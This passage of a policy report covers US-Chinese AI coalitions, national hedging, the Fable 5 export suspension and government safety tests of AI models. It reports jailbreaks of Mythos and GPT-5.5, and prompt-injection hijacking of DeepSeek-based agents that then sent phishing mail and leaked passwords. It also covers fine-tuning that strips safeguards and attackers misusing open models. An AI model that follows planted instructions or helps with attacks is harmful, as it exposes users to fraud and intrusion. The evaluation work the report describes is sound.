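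At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a looser document, the AI Opportunity statement. Some signed it without joining Pax Silica. Bahrain was one of them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's foreign ministry, commits its signatories to very little. It supports light regulation, joint research and private investment, and the signatories plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". It covers both open and closed models, and it does not mention China or include any promise to avoid another country's technology. But it uses the word "trusted" six times in roughly one page, which gives Washington room to argue later that Chinese technology does not qualify.

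The Pax Silica Declaration is not binding either. Its members gain access to shared investment projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the US government committed $50 million to PaxPass, an application for moving AI goods across borders more quickly. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test it first.

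When an applicant asked whether grants from the programme's fund could support projects in non-signatory countries such as Nigeria, the State Department (2026) replied that activities were limited to the countries and economies named in its funding notice. Fifty million dollars is a small reward by the AI industry's standards, so governments probably join more in the hope of investment and easier access to American chips.

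Members also bargain over the terms. In May 2026 a Philippine official said that Washington had asked for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone to operate under American law, and that Manila had refused.

### The letter to 35 signatories

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported on a State Department draft that would add a condition for membership in Washington's coalition, excluding governments that also signed up to Beijing's framework (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, reprinted by ChinaTechNews, 2026). The draft is addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement, including the United States, so presumably 34 governments would receive it.

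The officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that goes beyond a "membership subscription". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, points out that the draft never names China. The draft also includes a request that the signatories had not agreed to, since neither document they signed contains an exclusivity clause.

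It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. The draft had no date, Reuters could not establish when it would go out, and the State Department declined to comment on leaked documents. The September commentary in Caixin Global says Singapore had received a letter by August telling it to choose. But RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*, published in mid-September, says only that Washington was "signaling" that countries might not be able to belong to both.

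The State Department has now said publicly that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision of superintelligence. The Associated Press quoted the statement in a report of 25 October, which Fortune published as *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). The word "substantively" gives everyone involved some leeway. A government could sign China's agreement, send a junior diplomat to the meetings and still argue that it had complied. According to the report, Kazakhstan was still a member of both groups ten weeks after the draft leaked.

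### What China's organisation can require

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya.

China's AI alliance had 38 signatories by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight of the nine newcomers, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. All eight signed on 30 or 31 July, two weeks before the American draft leaked, so this growth was not a reaction to it.

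WAICO is the more formal body, because its members founded it by a signed agreement and it has a permanent seat in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises the agreement as promoting cooperation, global governance and the healthy development of AI. The summary mentions no duty to buy Chinese technology, adopt Chinese standards or avoid American suppliers. Beijing would find such a duty awkward to defend, because it argued in a paper for a United Nations meeting that same month that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology.

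China mostly offers training and access. Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, lists 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres in several regions and wider use of Mazu, a Chinese early weather warning system. If China divided the training places evenly among the other 37 signatories, each would get only about 27 a year. China's free model weights are probably more useful to most members, who could download them without joining the group.

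Chinese officials present those weights as part of the same offer. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping has promised AI as an "international public good" and that Chinese state media have accused Washington of trying to build an "AI Iron Curtain". Russia is also a member, and its deputy prime minister told reporters that Moscow hoped to use the organisation to promote Russian models abroad.

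Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by the Associated Press, attributes the difference in tone between Washington and Beijing to their existing alliances. Washington already has a large network of allies and can risk threatening some of them, while Beijing has to win over third countries to build a coalition.

### Who has joined what

The table shows the positions of six governments in mid-September 2026, with examples of the AI technology that they or their companies use or restrict.

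| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | What it buys, allows or restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Data-centre deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion; record Chinese investment |
| Singapore | December 2025 | No | Publicly funded models built on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen |
| India | February 2026 | No | No Huawei or ZTE equipment in 5G; start-ups use Chinese models |
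| Italy | 30 July 2026 | No | Regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 |
| Malaysia | No | 16 July 2026 | Data centres with Nvidia chips; trade deal tied to US export controls |
| Indonesia | No | 16 July 2026 | Indonesian-language model built partly on Gemma |

The membership lists support the two-stack forecast more than any usage data do. In mid-August, 24 states, not counting the EU, had signed the Pax Silica Declaration and 38 had signed WAICO's agreement, but only Kazakhstan had signed both. If governments had joined at random, about four or five countries would be expected on both lists. Existing alliances explain much of the difference. Japan would not have joined a Chinese-led organisation in any case, and Washington would not have invited Iran. About 110 of the United Nations' 193 members had signed neither document, even if the EU's signature counts for all its member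 states.

Membership of an international AI coalition is a poor guide to the technology a country uses. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, the American coalition, but its government pays for models built on China's Qwen. Indonesia helped found WAICO, the Chinese organisation, but one of its best-known language models is built partly on Google's Gemma. Airlangga Hartarto, the Indonesian minister who signed in Shanghai, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. Malaysia accepted American conditions on chips in October 2025 and joined WAICO nine months later.

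**Kazakhstan** is the most direct test of the American warning. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign WAICO's agreement. The country has critical minerals that chipmakers need and cheap electricity for data centres, so both sides have reasons to tolerate its double membership. The United States plans an economic security zone there to protect mineral supplies. Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials.

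Kazakhstan's hardware choice is less balanced than its diplomacy. The government's planned "data center valley" involves Nvidia, so the country would be relying on American chips regardless of what it signs in Shanghai. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country did not want a binary choice but was in a "very precarious spot". The United States could do far more damage by delaying chip licences than by expelling Kazakhstan from a non-binding coalition.

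**Singapore** had more reason to feel misled. According to the Caixin commentary, the Trump administration assured it in May 2026 that membership of Pax Silica did not require it to choose between the United States and China, and three months later told it to choose. The commentary argues that a ban on Chinese models would hollow out Singapore's economy. That seems exaggerated, because a bank such as OCBC could replace Qwen with Gemma at moderate cost. The greater loss would be Singapore's position as an Asian base for both American and Chinese companies.

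In India, the government and the private sector have made different choices. The government signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026 and did not join WAICO. India hosted an international AI summit the same month, where Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI and offered partners American technology as a route to "real AI sovereignty" (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)).

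The Carnegie Endowment notes that Indian media first treated Pax Silica as a semiconductor group, although the State Department had always presented it as mainly about AI. This difference affects what India thinks it has agreed to. A promise about chips and telecom equipment would change little for India, because it already avoids Chinese hardware, but a promise about AI could affect the many Indian start-ups that use DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi to keep costs down.

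Italy is the clearest case of alignment among the six. It signed on 30 July 2026. After the draft leaked, Decode39, an Italian foreign-policy site, wrote that for Italy "the strategic choice has already been made" and that the rest of the state still had to act accordingly. But Italy made that choice before the American warning became public, and it had left China's Belt and Road Initiative in 2023, so its foreign policy was already moving towards Washington. The decision binds the government's diplomacy more than the economy, since an Italian engineering firm can still download Qwen.

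### Bans on foreign models

Government bans on Chinese AI are common but narrow. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, and the Czech government followed that summer. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 and let them resume in April, after the company changed how it handled personal data. In October 2026 the United States banned Chinese AI in federal civilian agencies.

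Some restrictions apply to American products too. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek because the company would not properly explain what it did with users' data, and two years earlier it had pushed OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. India's finance ministry told its staff in early 2025 to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office computers. These rules depend on how a service handles data, so a supplier from either country could return if it met the conditions.

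China keeps American services out of its own market more thoroughly. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots with the authorities before offering them, and regulators can block foreign services that break the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also contribute to the separation by refusing to serve customers in China.

None of the foreign bans listed above stops private companies in general from running downloaded Chinese weights on their own machines. Even the American government, which objects most strongly to Chinese models, has not forbidden Coinbase to use them. American companies sent more than half of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, a month before the draft letter leaked. This weakens the American case abroad, because Singapore could reasonably ask why its own companies should be stricter.

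### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could also cut off foreign access to American AI. On 12 June, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that both models were now under export controls. The controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

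An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had used prompts to get around the model's safety rules. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. The German broadcaster DW also reports that jailbreaking was the stated national security reason.

Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone. The company presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of every user, including foreign employees of American firms. The interruption was short, and by September Anthropic was publicly offering a successor, Fable 5.1. But any foreign hospital or bank that had built a service on Fable 5 lost access to the model without warning, because of a dispute it had no part in.

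The suspension undercut the program for exporting American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" remove the best models from foreign use made the program's strategy irrelevant. Foreign governments might conclude that they should not build their future on American AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, called the decision another wake-up call for Europe. Stanford FSI wrote that the reaction abroad focused mainly on an American "kill switch" and much less on the dangerous capabilities that had prompted the order.

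Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. European customers began to look for alternatives, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States. The comparison suggests lasting distrust but not a mass departure, since American companies still lead Europe's cloud market by a wide margin more than a decade later.

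Governments' next steps fit that pattern. Two weeks after the order, 34 of them signed the AI Opportunity statement, and the EU joined Pax Silica. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, but many of the projects began before June, so the figure does not measure the effect of the suspension. Companies seem to have reacted mainly by adding a second supplier, often one with open-weight models. The episode gave them a reason to mix American and Chinese models, the opposite of what the exports program was meant to achieve.

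The order also does not fit a world of two blocs very well. It drew the line between Americans and everyone else, so even users in Britain, a founder of Pax Silica, lost access. Lutnick later moved towards a bloc when he suggested at the G7 summit that "trusted partners" could have privileged access to the newest models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, sees a risk in making access to American AI a privilege. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, defended the government's caution at the June summit, saying it was managing the release of the most advanced models so that friends and partners did not come under attack (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026)).

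### Whether hedging can last

Several analysts expect the room for hedging to shrink, and the Associated Press reports a view among experts that countries may at some point have to pick one group. The United States controls the layer that is hardest to replace, but it has not yet used that control to punish membership of WAICO. The November 2026 chip rule, for example, does not follow membership. Of the five countries with new licence requirements, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are founders of the Chinese organisation, Singapore is a founder of the American one, and Thailand was a founder of neither. Washington could decide to make licences easier for countries that stay out of WAICO, which would be much stronger pressure than a letter.

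Stanford FSI adds that hedging countries may lose leverage as they use it. A country that threatens to withhold minerals or energy gives its customers a reason to find another source, so the threat may work only once. A government's leverage also depends heavily on the gap between the best closed models and the open ones. If American closed models pulled far ahead, losing access to them would do a government more harm, and it would have to give Washington more in return for keeping it. Open models are only about three or four months behind, so a government can refuse and still have good models to use.

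Others argue that a ban on downloadable models cannot work because, as the Caixin commentary points out, a government would have to police every developer and company. Even closed models are difficult to contain. CEPA mentions reports that people in China gained access to Mythos.

This argument holds for individuals and small companies but is weaker for large organisations. If Singapore's financial regulator told banks to stop using Chinese models, OCBC would stop, because it is audited and could lose its licence. Ministries, hospitals and telecom companies would comply too. A partial ban could remove Chinese models from much of a country's regulated economy within months, while students and start-ups kept using them.

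The difficult part of banning Chinese models would be deciding whether the ban covered products derived from them. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, was built on Kimi, which its customers did not know at first. A government would also have to decide whether the ban applied to its own projects, such as the version of Singapore's SEA-LION that is built on a Chinese model. Compliance would be hard to check if the ban covered derivatives, but if it didn't, Chinese models could still be used under other names.

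A government that wants to ban Chinese models could therefore do so, but Washington could not easily verify that a reluctant government was enforcing a ban. A hedging country could announce restrictions on official use, as many already have, and leave private companies alone. Heavier pressure could also backfire. Hass warned in 2025 that an overbearing American approach might push South-East Asian countries towards Chinese AI.

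Beijing could also end governments' hedging between the two stacks. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have considered restricting overseas access to Chinese models. If they did, governments such as Singapore's and Kenya's would have two unreliable suppliers. The workshop memo discusses a "third stack" for that case, in which middle powers would pool their purchasing and build on open models and varied hardware. According to the memo, they would probably struggle to organise one, partly because Washington might offer individual countries better terms to stay out.

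## Safety tests, standards and norms when adoption is mixed

Most governments still allow hybrid stacks, but several companies in different countries then share responsibility for one system. In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Accra uses AI to summarise patients' notes and draft discharge letters, and one summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A Ghanaian software company adapted an open-weight Qwen model for the system, adjusting it to local medical terms and to Twi, a Ghanaian language. The hospital runs the model on Nvidia chips that it rents from Amazon in South Africa.

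### Who controls the hospital's model

| Party | What it decides | Where its control ends |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Training, built-in refusals, licence | When it publishes the weights |
| Software company | Local training data, tests, contract with the hospital | When the hospital changes the system itself |
| Amazon | Terms of use, access to the machines | When the hospital moves the files elsewhere |
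| Hospital | Which tasks the model does, who checks its output | At what the model learned before it arrived |
| Ghana's regulators | Rules on patient data and medical practice | At the border |

Alibaba, which developed Qwen, doesn't know that the hospital exists. Qwen's usual licence, Apache 2.0, requires users to do little more than keep the copyright notices, and it disclaims nearly all liability. China's main rules on chatbots cover services for the public inside China, so they don't apply to the hospital in Accra. Amazon could close the hospital's account, but a cloud company that only rents out machines doesn't normally read what its customers compute on them, so it wouldn't notice the missing allergy.

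Ghana's authorities can fine the hospital or order it to stop using the system. They can't make Alibaba retrain the model, and they would need foreign cooperation to get records from Amazon. The hospital and its software supplier therefore have most of the practical control over the system, although they know little about how Alibaba trained the model.

A closed model involves fewer parties. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI could update GPT-5.5's safeguards centrally after British government testers found a way around the model's protections against malicious hacking, although a configuration problem kept the testers from verifying the final version. The same central control let Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers in June 2026. The hospital in Accra cannot lose its model that way, but it has to find and fix the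 model's faults itself.

### What government tests have found

Few hospitals can examine a model with billions of parameters, so most depend on tests that others publish. Many of the best-known tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, which tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

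NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. CAISI also tested agents, which are programs that use a model to act for a user, for example by reading and sending email. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

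Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". OpenAI is also foreign to a hospital administrator in Accra, who might apply Lutnick's warning to American AI.

Lutnick's comment points to the main objection to CAISI's work, which is that the centre both tests AI systems and promotes American ones. It has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include evaluating the systems of "adversaries", resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. An agency with these tasks can still measure accurately, but it also decides which comparisons to publicise. The 2025 summary, for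 instance, gave the hijacking result only as a ratio. A twelvefold difference would worry a hospital much less if the lower rate were 0.1 per cent than if it were 5 per cent.

CAISI's later reports are more informative. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the setup. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test whose questions could not have leaked into its training. Z.ai had published no results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

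The safeguards were uneven. GLM-5.2 refused most of the overtly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used jailbreaks. But it never refused to help in 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software, where nobody stated a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. It resisted hijacking well. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded, and attacks that CAISI generated for each model took longer to work on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models, though American closed models resisted better still. DeepSeek had done badly less than a year before, so GLM-5.2's results show that Chinese models do not always have weak security.

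CAISI also compared safeguards under different conditions. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights and did not test Z.ai's own service. This is the right comparison for the hospital in Accra, which would run downloaded weights too. But the result depends on how a developer supplies its model as well as on the developer's country. An American open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would also come without the developer's filters.

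Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no mandate to promote American technology, and its results broadly agree with CAISI's. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall capability as about eight months behind the American frontier.

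In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and they published their results four days before the planned release of its weights. They let the model attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these averages:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
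|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on a test of software attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of the tasks. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the goal, so the result applies to small, badly protected organisations, including many hospitals. The software score is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI's own July assessment had given GLM-5.2 21 per cent on the same benchmark.

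Other countries can carry out such tests too. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 30 October 2026. It found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AISI estimates that the computing for one attempt at the simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts cost less than $500. The expensive part is employing people who can build such a network and interpret what the model did in it.

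### Political bias

In its first evaluation, CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a buyer who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

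The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. American models have leanings too. Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University asked a range of models to describe several thousand political figures and found that their judgements of these figures varied with the developer's region and the language of the question.

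Political training may affect an AI model's work on tasks that aren't political. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politics affected DeepSeek-R1's programming. The model wrote code with security flaws in 19 per cent of neutral cases, and in 27 per cent when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such flaws, thought the effect was more likely an accident of training than deliberate. If political training can affect code, a narrow political questionnaire won't find all of its effects. A hospital that uses AI summaries would be sensible to check whether they get worse for patients from particular groups, whichever country the model comes from.

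### What survives adaptation

Developers rarely retest a model as thoroughly as its maker did, and adaptation changes it in ways they may not intend.

Developers can reduce a model's political bias by retraining it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that this removed the censorship without weakening the model's reasoning. Can Rager and colleagues later examined a smaller version of the retrained model. It answered freely at full precision, but a compressed copy again gave some answers that followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. Many small users compress models, storing each parameter in fewer bits, to run them on cheap hardware. A correction that works in the original model may therefore fail in the compressed copy that a hospital runs.

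Safeguards often weaken unintentionally. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training a model further on ordinary, harmless instructions made it more likely to answer harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3 per cent to 16 per cent for Meta's Llama 2, and from 5.5 per cent to 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both models were American and one was closed, so the problem applies to adaptation in general. The models are old and developers have since worked on the problem, but an adapted model may still lack the original's safeguards.

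Tests of the original Qwen therefore don't establish how the hospital's version behaves. Developers have published more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, far more than any public institute could examine. Only the company that adapts a model is well placed to test the result. The software company in Accra could ask the model the same few hundred questions before and after adapting it, in English and in Twi, and show the hospital both sets of answers. This would take days, and no international rule currently requires it.

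### Weights that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy that needs no further contact with the developer. Hugging Face can delete the model's page, but not the copies people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old one keeps working for anyone who doesn't switch. The developer also can't see what people ask the downloaded copies, block an abusive user or repair a safeguard. AISI writes that once developers release the weights, "these options are lost permanently". The model will still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but CAISI (2026) warns that people who host a model themselves can circumvent these refusals, however robust they are.

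Attackers are already using such models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models, while others had bought illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency found that the techniques weren't new, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and less expensive. It thought that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. The agency reported on open models in general, so we can't tell from its findings how much Chinese models contribute. The resold access also shows that keeping a model closed only partly prevents misuse.

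Developers can still test and strengthen a model's controls before release. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to do this because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI called it the first Chinese release to be publicly delayed on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

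Z.ai's two-week pause gave vetted security partners enough time to evaluate the model but did not change the final decision. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the episode gave some support to both sides of the argument over open models. Z.ai had at least published test scores and paused. But OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software, and they can keep that requirement indefinitely. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly warned about open models with near-frontier hacking skills three days after the announcement, though OpenAI competes with Z.ai for customers.

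After an open model is released, the companies that host it are the most useful point of control. Many users prefer to rent access to open models, and a host can filter requests and suspend accounts much as OpenAI does. Requiring large hosts to do this would cover a good deal of ordinary use, but it would miss people who run the weights on their own machines, including the most determined attackers. Z.ai has kept a little influence over hosts through its licence, which, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, requires very large hosting companies to pass a review whose scope Z.ai decides. For almost everyone else, the licence works like an ordinary permissive one.

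The users of a model, whom lawyers call deployers, can also have duties. The hospital could keep the original notes beside each summary, have a nurse check allergies and doses, and report serious errors to the health ministry. None of these steps depends on who made the model. If the hospital in Accra had taken them, someone would probably have caught the missing allergy before the patient took a tablet.

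The gap between open and closed models also gives defenders some time. If open models match today's best closed models in four to seven months, companies and governments have roughly that long to use the closed models to find and fix their weaknesses. A hospital in Ghana can benefit only if its software suppliers have access to those closed models, and Washington's willingness to cut off foreign users makes that less certain.

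### Chinese, European and ISO rules

Several sets of rules bear on a system like the hospital's, though none of them covers it fully.

| Rules | What they require | Who must follow them | Effect in Accra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Tests of answers, registration, labels on AI content | Providers of public services in China | Probably shaped the model's refusals |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; risk tests for the largest models | Developers that supply models in the EU | Useful documents, if Alibaba publishes them |
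| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing AI risks | Nobody, unless a customer or government insists | The hospital could demand a certificate |

China combines binding rules with voluntary guidance. Companies that offer a chatbot to the public must first test its answers. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, they prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. They also prepare questions that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. The topics to refuse include violence, discrimination, and threats to state power and national unity.

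The guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025. It lists dangers also recognised in Britain and the United States, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. It also covers flaws in open models that spread to the products built on them. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could in principle cover the release of model weights, which would affect users in other countries who download them.

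Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Models with freely licensed public weights are exempt from most of the documentation duties, but any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, open or not, falls under stricter rules on testing, security and incident reporting. Some of the largest Chinese models may well exceed that limit, though their developers seldom publish the figure. The Commission doesn't regard a licence as free and open if it imposes conditions on users above a certain size, so Z.ai could lose the exemption because of a review clause like the one for GLM-5.3.

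Adapted models fit the Act less well. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

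operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the software company in Accra wants to sell its system to a clinic in Lisbon. It has adapted a 32-billion-parameter model by training it three times on 50,000 letters of 500 tokens each, or 75 million tokens in all. That takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the limit. Even training on 100 billion tokens, the scale of the extra training behind Singapore's SEA-LION, would take about 1.9 × 10²² operations, still below the limit.

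European law treats nearly every derivative as the original developer's model, even though slight adaptation can weaken the model's safeguards. The EU AI Act's separate duties for high-risk products, including many medical devices, will close part of this gap, but they do not apply yet.

A joint committee of ISO and the IEC, two global standards bodies, writes the international AI standards, with American, Chinese and European experts all taking part. Companies most often use ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. An auditor checks whether an organisation has assigned responsibility for its AI, assessed the risks and kept records. Companies in both the United States and China hold certificates. The standard is useful to a buyer in Accra because its requirements are the same for suppliers from any country. But the auditor certifies the organisation and does not test its model, so a certified company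 can still sell a model that makes mistakes such as overlooking an allergy. European standards bodies are writing their own standards for the AI Act, partly because the international ones don't cover everything it requires.

The rules overlap most where the danger is physical or criminal. Chinese, European and American officials all want developers to test whether their models help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The rules conflict over politics. Refusing to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square helps a model pass the Chinese test but counts as censorship in CAISI's. No technical compromise can remove that conflict, but a developer could ship two versions, as phone makers do with Android. Moonshot's model already behaves almost like two versions, depending on the language.

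### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss the AI dangers they agree on. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed the agreement. Their statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government to an AI dialogue.

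Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the most useful outcome for third countries, because it could lead to comparable tests for the Chinese and American models they combine. But on 17 November, just before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

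At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

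For the hospital in Accra, the design of the alert channel matters more than the disagreement over global rules. As Bessent described it, each side would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. If a Ghanaian adaptation of Qwen failed on an American cloud, Alibaba might never hear about it, and Amazon might not regard the model as its own. Ghana is not part of the dialogue. A channel also open to third countries would catch more of the incidents that hybrid stacks produce.

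### Whether norms follow the supplier

A common worry is that countries buying Chinese technology will also adopt Chinese norms. Telecom equipment provides the best evidence on this, because Huawei has built networks abroad for more than two decades.

Some evidence supports the worry. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Martin Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition technology from China, but found no such pattern in American exports.

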